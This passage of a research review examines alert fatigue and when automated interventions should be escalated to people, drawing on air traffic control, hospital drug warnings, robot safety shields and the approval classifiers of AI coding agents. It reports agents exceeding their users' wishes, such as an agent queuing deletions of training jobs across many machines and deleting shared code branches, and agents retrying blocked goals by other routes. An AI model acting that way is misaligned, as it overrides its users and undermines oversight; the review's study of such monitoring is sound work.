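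Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with a range of 28 to 58 per cent. Centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that those unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers in these centres responded later. A conference paper on the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that these centres didn't have more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

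An alert about a problem that the controller has already solved is correct but useless, which may be why another study found a higher figure. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate that, for flights between airports, 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances.

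The result from Wickens and colleagues deserves weight because they had expected to find a cry wolf effect, but it has limits. Even at the worst false-alert rate in their data, precision was 42 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the opening example, and the study doesn't show how controllers would behave at that lower level. Controllers can also judge an alert at a glance because they have the same traffic on their own screens. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied on the system more to alert them to problems but complied with its alerts less, which is a bad combination.

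### How response follows reliability

In the laboratory, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton varied the reliability of alarms while keeping everything else the same (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, 1995). Participants had to decide whether to respond to the alarms while they worked on another task. Most responded to a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians' responses may follow the same pattern.

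Probability matching works badly, even though it feels sensible. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and there is no way to tell which, someone who answers 25 of them will catch only about six of the true ones. In the opening example, 90 of every 100 cases that need a person trigger an alert. Someone who answered 4 per cent of alerts, to match the alarm's precision, would answer about four of those 90.

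A better rule compares costs. Let p be the precision, L the loss that a response prevents when the alert is true, and c the cost of checking one alert. Checking pays if

p · L > c.

With a precision of 4.3 per cent, it's worth checking every alert whenever missing a case is more than 23 times as bad as having to do a check. If a check takes 30 seconds, missing a case would have to be worse than losing about 12 minutes. Ignoring an alarm because 96 per cent of its alerts are false can therefore be a serious mistake. The nurses in Philadelphia used information about which alarms were likely to matter, which was smarter than either matching or ignoring.

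Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* and estimated that a warning system with a reliability below about 70 per cent is worse than no system. Reliability in such experiments usually means how often the system is right overall, and the alarm in the opening example is right 98 per cent of the time by that measure. Real problems are also much more common in the laboratory than on a ward or a robot that rarely goes wrong, so the 70 per cent figure shouldn't be taken as a minimum for precision.

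### Three reasons to ignore an alert

The nurses' selective responses fit a third explanation, besides overload and desensitisation: rational discounting, in which people learn how much an alert is worth and respond accordingly. From the outside, all three look like a person who doesn't respond, but they call for different remedies:

| Explanation | What happens | What should help |
|---|---|---|
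| Desensitisation | A familiar alert stops attracting attention, even when it is useful | Changing how the alert looks or sounds, or retiring old alerts |
| Overload | Alerts arrive faster than the person can judge them | Fewer alerts, simpler work or more staff |
| Rational discounting | The person has learned that this alert seldom matters | Higher precision, or details that show which alerts do matter |

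Changing the sound of an alarm with 4 per cent precision might work for a week, until people learn that the new sound is no more reliable than the old one. Extra staff would help the security centre with 17,000 alerts but not a doctor who gets the same mistaken allergy warning at every visit. Telling people to take every alert seriously, a common response after an accident, treats discounting alerts as a moral failing and does not remove the cause.

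The hospital evidence supports discounting and overload more than desensitisation. Discounting and overload are hard to separate in practice, because people who receive useless alerts learn to expect little from alerts and also have less time for the rest. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), low-level reminders stopped fewer than 1 per cent of the prescriptions they concerned, while mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent. Any of the three explanations could account for the reminders' low rate.

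### From alerts to shield interventions

The same base-rate arithmetic applies to shields. When the water tank's shield blocks the valve at 95 litres, its precision as an alarm for overflows is one in 18, or about 6 per cent. Its precision as an alarm for events that need a person is even lower if most of those overflows wouldn't need one.

The problems of volume and repetition also apply to shield interventions. Ten robots like the one in the invented warehouse log, each making 10,000 decisions a day, would produce 4,000 interventions a day, most of them repeats. Grouping them into events would still leave 300 a day, the maximum manageable for one operator under ISA-18.2. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that the repeats would take up operators' time and also make them less likely to respond to other alerts.

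Ignoring a shield's message is usually less harmful, however. A child may die if a nurse ignores a true alarm, but a shield that brakes for a pedestrian does so whether or not the operator reads the message. (Approval prompts from AI coding agents differ here, because a person who approves without reading lets the action go ahead.) The operator does lose the chance to repair a faulty policy or free a stuck robot. Alert fatigue is therefore less dangerous with shields, but it is probably more likely, because a successful shield reduces L in the rule p · L > c and so gives people less reason to check. The exception is a dangerous state, where even the shield's best option exceeds the risk threshold. A quick human response might still prevent an accident there, but the operator may be slow to respond after weeks of learning that these messages can wait.

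Shields also make it harder to learn which messages matter. A nurse who walks into the room finds out whether the child is all right, but nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done, so an operator could read a thousand messages without getting better at spotting the important ones. Controllers can check a conflict alert against the radar display, but a shield often acts before there is anything to see. The operator is then in a similar position to controllers whose conflicts were hard to visualise, and those controllers complied less.

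The finding that most dismissals of drug warnings are correct may not apply to shield alerts either. Doctors dismiss these warnings correctly because they know the patient and made the decision that triggered the warning. The operator of a robot fleet did not make the decision that triggered the alert and usually has less information about the situation than the shield does, so there is less reason to trust the operator's dismissals.

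These differences are inferences, but an experiment could test them. Participants would supervise simulated robots while doing other work. The setup would resemble one of the two laboratory studies that Michels and colleagues found, in which Nagrecha and Baldwin had people respond to true alarms and ignore false ones during a memory task. The researchers would plant a few serious faults among the routine interventions and vary the precision and the number of repeated messages separately. Only some participants would learn afterwards what each blocked action would have led to. The experiment would have to run for several weeks, because desensitisation, if it happens, takes longer than an afternoon.

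## What have AI coding agents shown about asking people to approve actions?

Programmers already work in conditions much like those of that experiment. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer, and many ask the user for approval before running a command. A busy user may answer hundreds of these prompts in a day, and each one is useful only if the user reads it.

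### Guards for coding agents

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began handing most of these decisions to software in their widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the agent can read files without any check, and can edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks them. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, blocking when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. It applies more than twenty written rules, such as those against destroying data or weakening security, and compares the action with the user's request. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026),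 auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan.

Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with no network access by default. A separate reviewer model decides whether Codex can act outside the sandbox, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

Both guards resemble a post-shield, except that they don't substitute a safe action. They send the agent the reason for the block, and the agent has to propose another action. Every block already produces an explanation, but it goes to the agent rather than to a person.

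The resemblance ends with the proof:

| | Synthesised shield | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | A formal specification | Written instructions and the user's request |
| Prediction of effects | A world model | The classifier's reading of the command |
| Missed violations | None for a worst-case shield, if its model is right | An error rate, measured on test cases |
| What a block proves | The action failed a defined check | The classifier judged the action harmful or unauthorised |
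| A permitted alternative | Always exists in the winning region | May not exist |

The same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, so a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether it is safe. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a guard called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox first, reports the effects to a reviewer model, and undoes the command if the reviewer blocks it. They tested it on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe task that used the same request and command. The report reduced the share of safe tasks the reviewer blocked from 61.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and with it the reviewer stopped the harmful command in 84.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks. When a model predicted the effects instead of observing them, the reviewer still blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe tasks.

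A trial run is a good substitute for a world model when a computer can undo the action, but it wouldn't work for driving a car or sending an email.

Classifiers can also be inconsistent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model classify software tools by what they do, ten times each. Ten clear cases got the same labels every time, but five of ten difficult ones got different action labels on different runs. By contrast, a shield that looks up a stored risk gives the same answer each time.

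In return, nobody has to write a formal specification, which would be nearly impossible for many requests. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on the code. The agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The classifier is designed to block this, whereas a shield could do so only if someone had specified in advance what "clean up" permits.

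### Users approve 97 per cent of prompts

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. These high rates alone don't show that people aren't reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's reviewer model examines every request it receives and still approves about 99 per cent, so an attentive person might well approve 97 per cent.

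Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans. A plan offers more to disagree with than a single action, including matters of taste, but it is also much easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, also gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both).

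Many programmers admit that they approve agents' requests carelessly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

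Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about their work with agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to often approve at least one type of action without close review than those who didn't (70 against 43 per cent). This may be because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more actions, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

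### A test with 1,053 people

Surveys can't show how many dangerous commands people would catch, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure this. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

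The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5 per cent of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands that auto mode missed.

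Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks more like alert fatigue than most of the hospital evidence does. It could also be rational discounting, since someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so testers who saw it late may also have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster.

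The test has other limits. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gives no rate of false blocks for this test. A guard that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The most important limit for using interventions as signals is that every tester received a stream of ordinary prompts. No group received only a few well-chosen prompts, or prompts that explained why the command might be dangerous. The result is strong evidence against asking about everything, but it gives little evidence of how people would respond to a rare escalation with a good explanation.

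Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the sample contains only flagged sessions, so the gap may partly reflect who uses each mode and what gets flagged.

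### Approval burden and false blocks

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) defines approval burden as the number of approvals per task and the time they take. Automatic review greatly reduces the number of approvals users have to give. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. Instead, a reviewer model approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Automatic review therefore reduced the number of interruptions from 720 to 3.

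A guard that rarely asks for approval can still cause many tasks to fail. Sigdel and Baral tested sets of fixed rules in 225 simulated runs that involved no people or language models. The strictest set prevented 68 per cent of violations and asked for approval about once in 45 tasks, but the share of tasks that succeeded fell from 36 per cent without rules to 7 per cent.

False blocks also need to be counted, and the unit used to count them matters as much as it does for shields. The March version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. The quick first check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent. The full process caught 83 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between 70 and 91 per cent.

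Other guards look worse, partly because researchers count wrongful blocks by task or episode. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to enforce rules such as a limit on transfer size. In their main test, it blocked something in 7.5 per cent of harmless episodes and stopped the violation in about 92 per cent of harmful ones. One rival blocked something in only 2.8 per cent of harmless episodes but stopped 67 per cent of violations, and another blocked something in 28 per cent of harmless episodes. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), one classifier removed a needed permission in 11 per cent of tasks, and another did so in 21 per cent.

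Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4 per cent isn't necessarily better than these figures. If false blocks were independent, a session of 100 harmless actions would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰).

Most blocks may still be false, as with other alarms for rare events. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a classifier with these error rates produces about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones. The false blocks are tolerable because the message goes to the agent, which usually has to make just one more attempt.

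### Three blocks in a row

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approval after three consecutive blocks or 20 in one session. If it is running without a user present, the process ends. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex reviewer, describes a similar rule. Codex abandons its current turn, meaning its work on the user's latest message, after three consecutive denials or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. In both systems a count of interventions triggers an escalation, so they are the closest deployed examples of what has been proposed for shields.

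Neither company has published how often the rules take effect, or how often the person who then takes over finds a real problem. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions contain at least one block, so at most about 10 per cent could reach either limit. OpenAI's figure of three stops in 10,000 actions includes every time Codex chose to ask the user, as well as the times its rule took effect.

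If false blocks happened independently on 0.4 per cent of actions, three in a row would start about once in 16 million actions. But after a false block, an agent tries another route to the same goal, and the classifier may well block that too. If each new attempt has an even chance of being blocked, one false block in four leads to three in a row, or about one such run per 1,000 actions. Three consecutive blocks therefore indicate that the agent is stuck on something the classifier keeps blocking. The cause may be a dangerous goal or a mistaken classifier, and it is reasonable to ask a person about either.

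The limit of 20 is cruder because an agent can reach it through false blocks alone if the session is long enough. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that does nothing wrong reaches it in about 5,000 actions, which matters more as people leave agents running for hours. OpenAI's limit of ten in the last 50 avoids this problem because it is based on a rate.

None of these limits accounts for severity. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude attempted to stop processes across about two thousand machine units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A counter would treat this the same as a false block on a harmless script, just as the warehouse robot's approach to a person counted as one intervention out of 40. Anthropic reports that Claude often asks the user after a block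 without waiting for the limit, but in those cases the agent that was just blocked decides whether to escalate.

### Would people read rarer prompts more carefully?

When Claude Code falls back to manual approval, the user gets the same kind of prompt that the testers mostly approved, but it comes after a long silence and a series of blocks. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 64 per cent said they check unexpected requests more carefully, which is encouraging but only a self-report.

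Yan's experiment gives a less encouraging answer. It had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far:

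| | Every action needs approval | A model selects the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 18 | 10 |
| Share of prompts about an action that went too far | 39% | 70% |
| Share of those actions refused | 59.6% | 53.9% |

The selection almost halved the number of prompts and raised their precision from 39 to 70 per cent, yet people refused slightly fewer of the actions that went too far. Higher precision should help people who have learned to ignore bad alerts, but these participants had only a few minutes to learn anything. Some may also have liked the extra actions. In both groups, more than 80 per cent approved an unrequested but low-risk call to the airport to confirm the flight.

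A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, the group stopped only 40 per cent of such actions. People who say they want to be asked may therefore still approve most of what they are asked about.

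### Approving more and interrupting more

Besides answering approval prompts, people can supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

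Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may simply come from having fewer approval prompts. When an agent waits for approval at every step, users have little to interrupt, and they can stop an action by refusing it. The study also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented, so it can't show that experienced users supervise better.

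Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. When Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 by cause, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues gave similar reasons. They had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65 per cent), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent), or changed more than they had requested (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. When asked where an agent should stop and check with them, 65 per cent chose changes to critical or security-sensitive code, which a guard could detect, but 57 per cent chose ambiguous instructions, which may never lead to a blocked action.

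## When should an intervention be logged, explained or sent to a person?

An approval prompt holds up an action until somebody answers, so it has to interrupt. A shield has already stopped the unsafe action by the time anyone hears about it. The remaining problem is usually slower, such as a faulty policy or a robot that can't get past an obstacle, so telling a person can often wait. The exception is a dangerous state, where even the action the shield chooses may end in an accident.

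Many drug warnings can wait too. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others either flagged problems doctors were already dealing with or didn't matter in practice.

### What waiting costs

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013) worked out in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* when a computer should interrupt its user about a new email. People eventually read their email without an alert, so an alert only makes them read it sooner. Its value is the loss that would otherwise build up before the user looked unprompted, and the computer should interrupt only if this loss exceeds the harm from the interruption.

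A shield's log is a kind of inbox. Suppose that a developer reads it every morning and that an interruption costs 5 units. The other numbers are invented too:

| Event | Chance that it needs a person | Loss from waiting, if it does | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes a corner too fast | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Robot is stuck behind a pallet | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Drone is in a dangerous state | 30% | 100 | 30 |

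The corner can wait until the morning, and the other two can't.

The cost of an interruption depends on what the person is doing. Users of the calendar software in *Coordinates* (2013) assigned dollar costs to interruptions during different kinds of meeting and during free periods, and the software weighted these costs by the chance that the user was in the meeting. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the user is in a meeting where an interruption costs $20, and an interruption otherwise costs $2, the expected cost is $14.60. A robot operator could set values for shift changes and quiet hours in the same way.

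An immediate alert must also leave time for a response. A car in a dangerous state may have two seconds left, which is too little time for a remote operator to respond. A drone that can hover for ten minutes in rising wind gives its operator time to pick a landing site. The alert should depend on the state, whether or not the shield intervenes, because the policy may happen to propose the safest action in a state that is just as dangerous, leaving the shield nothing to replace.

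### The escalation condition

Let p be the probability that a case needs a person. If it does, the loss is L₀ without a response and L₁ with one, and asking costs c whether or not the case was real. The expected cost is p · L₀ for staying silent and c + p · L₁ for asking, so the system should escalate when

p · B > c, where B = L₀ − L₁.

B is the benefit of the person's response. This is the earlier rule for when an alert is worth checking, but here the system applies it before sending the alert.

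Suppose that a review costs 5 units and a caught problem saves 100. The break-even precision is then 5/100, or 5 per cent. The alarm from the earlier base-rate example, with one real case in 1,000 decisions a day, falls just short. Now compare it with an invented trigger that sends alerts only in dangerous states:

| | Broad alarm | Dangerous states only |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 90% | 60% |
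| False alarms on other decisions | 2% | 0.2% |
| Alerts per day | 20.9 | 2.6 |
| Precision | 4% | 23% |
| Savings per day | 90 | 60 |
| Cost of reviews per day | 104 | 13 |
| Net result per day | −14 | +47 |
| Real cases missed in 100 days | 10 | 40 |

The narrow trigger passes easily but misses four times as many real cases as the broad alarm. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed case does. If a caught problem saves 200 units, the break-even precision drops to 2.5 per cent and the broad alarm also passes, with a net gain of 76 units a day, but the narrow trigger is still better because it gains 107. Assuming that the broad alarm catches everything the narrow one does, its 18.3 extra alerts a day find only 0.3 extra cases, a precision of 1.6 per cent. The extra alerts are worthwhile only if a caught problem saves more than about 305 units. An engineer considering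 a more sensitive trigger should therefore work out the precision of the added alerts separately, because the overall precision can look acceptable even when theirs is poor.

These figures assume that the person always responds correctly. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent later on. If operators caught real problems at those rates, B would drop from 100 to 17 and then to 5. The break-even precision would be 29 per cent early on and 100 per cent later, when reviews would only break even if every alarm were correct.

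The hardest number to obtain is p, the chance that a person is needed. In their survey of robots that handle objects, Kim and colleagues say that methods for triggering interventions based on uncertainty are immature, and they list the calibrated choice of interventions as a research direction. A shield's risk estimate isn't a substitute for p, because it gives the chance of a violation.

### Learning to defer

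Computer scientists study a closely related problem called "learning to defer", in which a system learns when to decide a case itself and when to hand it to a human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained the predictor and the deferral rule together.

Their own system is a language model that answers questions and can pass them to an expert, who in their model is always right. Each answer comes with a confidence level j, for instance the number of repeated attempts that agreed. If answers at that level are correct with probability hⱼ and a wrong answer costs cₑ, the best rule defers when

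cₑ · (1 − hⱼ) > M.

This is the escalation condition in different notation, except that M includes both the review and the delay each deferred question causes for the questions queued behind it.

Waiting costs grow faster than the queue. Suppose the expert finishes one case per round with probability μ, and each waiting case costs w per round. Saketos and colleagues show that clearing a queue of b cases then costs w · b(b + 1)/(2μ) on average. With w = 1 and μ = ½, adding a case to an empty queue costs 2 units, and adding one behind four others costs 10. If a review costs 5 and no further cases arrive, the total cost of asking is 7 units with an empty queue and 15 with four cases waiting. With a saving of 100, the break-even precision rises from 7 to 15 per cent, so an alert worth sending when the queue is empty may not be worth sending when four cases are waiting. In a test on medical exam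 questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the expert finished each case before the next round, but it was essential for good results when work piled up.

People also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system that tracks how many cases its expert has already handled. One of their simulated experts starts at 90 per cent accuracy, warms up to 100 and then declines towards 70. The system learns to send hard cases to the expert early on and to keep them once the expert is exhausted. It was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant. But they took the shape of the decline from psychological research and did not measure it in people at work. Their model also bases fatigue only on the number of cases, so it leaves out what an operator learns from repeated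 useless alerts.

This carries over to shields only in part. An expert in these studies takes over the decision, but by the time a person hears about an intervention, the shield has usually made the decision already. B is therefore often smaller for shields, which weakens the case for asking a person.

### Grouping repeated interventions

The warehouse robot that followed a trolley too closely produced 31 interventions for one event. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes the same problem in software that helps a person supervise soldiers, vehicles and robots. Once a team member falls behind the plan, it keeps falling further behind, and a simple monitor sends alert after alert. Their software estimates the value of each alert before deciding whether to send it. Domain experts judged fewer than 10 per cent of its alerts unwanted, a far better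 result than most hospital alarms achieve, but this figure excludes alerts the software held back.

A grouping rule has to define when an event ends. It could end after a fixed number of quiet steps, but Hoque and colleagues use a rule that suits shields better. Their robot asks for help when its risk or the novelty of its situation is among the highest it has seen. It takes back control only when its risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the person's. The gap between the two risk limits reduces rapid switching between robot and person. A shield's log could likewise open an event when risk exceeds 0.05 and close it only when risk falls below 0.02. A robot whose risk hovers around 0.05 would produce one event instead of dozens. A second message about the same event would make sense only if the event became more severe, for example if the robot behind the trolley entered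 a dangerous state.

Unrelated events can also share a message. In Horvitz and colleagues' model, the values of the items add up, while the disruption from interrupting the reader grows more slowly. Suppose four events are each worth 2 units to the reader, a message about one causes 5 units of disruption, and a message about all four causes 7. Each separate message then has a net loss of 3 units, while the combined message has a net gain of 1. Horvitz and colleagues note that adding the values overstates the total if the items are related. For example, 31 reports about one trolley are worth hardly more than a single report.

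Combining messages can lead people to dismiss a serious warning along with several trivial ones. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) describes software at one Boston hospital that shows all its drug warnings in a batch when the doctor signs the orders, and lets the doctor dismiss the whole batch with one click. A daily summary of interventions should therefore put the most severe event first and prompt for a response to that event alone.

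### Tiers by severity

The best-known evidence for ranking alerts comes from Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*. They compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed its warnings differently according to severity, and the other did not. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with

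| | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100 per cent is less impressive because the software refused to process those orders at all. A shield works similarly, so its interventions also "succeed" every time. The result for moderately severe alerts is more relevant to messages, since doctors could dismiss those alerts, but the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

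Wright and colleagues studied what happened when the Boston hospital replaced a strongly tiered system. The old software blocked the worst drug combinations, interrupted doctors about moderate ones, and displayed mild ones without interrupting. The new software interrupted doctors for all three and distinguished them only by colour, icon and label. Interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most severe warnings fell from 100 to 8.4 per cent, and of moderate ones from 29.3 to 7.5 per cent. The new system's longer list of minor interactions could explain part of this drop, but acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs. For citalopram, an antidepressant, with omeprazole, a stomach medicine, it fell from 29.6 to 8.9 per cent.

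The hospital then hid the mildest warnings unless a doctor asked to see them. This halved the number of interaction warnings, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1 to 12.7 per cent. Wright and colleagues suspect that the timing and design of the warnings mattered more than their number. People who have learned to ignore a system may also be slow to trust it again.

A hospital in Baltimore had a similar experience when it switched off drug-interaction warnings of intermediate severity. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), among orders that produced a single alert, doctors accepted 2.1 per cent of interaction warnings before the change (398 of 19,217) and 3.9 per cent afterwards (175 of 4,461). Precision improved, but the number of orders that doctors cancelled fell by more than half. The improvement did not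 extend to other warnings, as acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly and acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed the same.

A randomised trial in Dutch intensive-care units had a better result. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan, in which units switched in random order to warnings tailored to intensive care. In the completed trial, the tailored system warned doctors only about high-risk interactions. The trial covered nine units and 9,887 patients, and with the tailored warnings the units gave 12 per cent fewer high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 doses (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 18). This is stronger evidence than acceptance rates because it measures what patients received. However, four of the nine units had no such warnings beforehand, so some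 of the benefit may come from adding good alerts rather than removing poor ones.

For a shield, the tiers could follow the kind of state and the loss from waiting:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Dangerous state, with time for a person to help | Immediate alert |
| Robot stuck, or the shield keeps blocking the same goal | Message to the operator once waiting costs more than interrupting |
| Large correction close to a person | Report to the developer the same day |
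| Manoeuvre that a passenger probably felt | Short reason on a screen, with more on request |
| Any other intervention | Log entry only |

The log should contain every intervention, including those in the higher tiers. This table is an inference from the evidence on medical alerts and the studies of passengers, and nobody appears to have tested it.

### Detecting a change in the rate

Some faults never produce a single intervention worth reporting. A loose sensor might raise a robot's total from three minor events a day to six. A cumulative-sum test, a standard method in factory quality control, detects such shifts by adding up small excesses:

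Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here xₜ is the number of events on day t, and k lies between the normal rate and the rate that would be a concern. The total returns to zero in normal times and climbs when the excess persists. With k = 4.5 and a limit of 5, an invented week or so might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
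| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The test notifies the developer on day 8, although no single day had an unusual number of events. A rule that sends an alert on any day with more than eight events would not have sent one. Yet if event counts on normal days follow a Poisson distribution with an average of three, both rules give a false alarm about once every nine months.

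The test can't identify the cause of a change. In Boston, it would have reacted within days when drug warnings jumped from 2 to 11 per 100 orders, even though the number of orders had stayed about the same and only the software had changed. Engineers who change a shield's threshold or world model should restart the test with a new normal rate. They should also count events per kilometre or per delivery so that a busy week doesn't look like a fault.

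### A budget of alerts

An engineer who can't quantify the burden of an interruption can still limit how many the operator gets. Mguni and colleagues offer indirect support for choosing interruptions carefully under such a limit. Their controllers, which learn when to act, did better than a standard controller at every limit on actions that was tight enough to matter. With no limit, the advantage disappeared. The actions were things like insulin doses, not messages, but the same reasoning applies, because choosing the best moments matters only when the system can't act at all of them.

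With a fixed budget of three alerts per shift, the system will send three poor alerts on a quiet day and stop after the third on a day when a sensor fails across the whole fleet. The budget should therefore be a maximum, each alert that counts towards it should also satisfy p · B > c, and alerts about dangerous states should not count towards it. The rising queue penalty in Saketos and colleagues' model has much the same effect, but more gradually.

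Zhang and colleagues also set a minimum number of cases for their expert, which helps their method reach a chosen division of labour. A minimum could also help an operator who sees one alert a month stay in practice. Simulated cases could perhaps fill the quota, so that nobody has to send the operator poor alerts.

### Explanations on request

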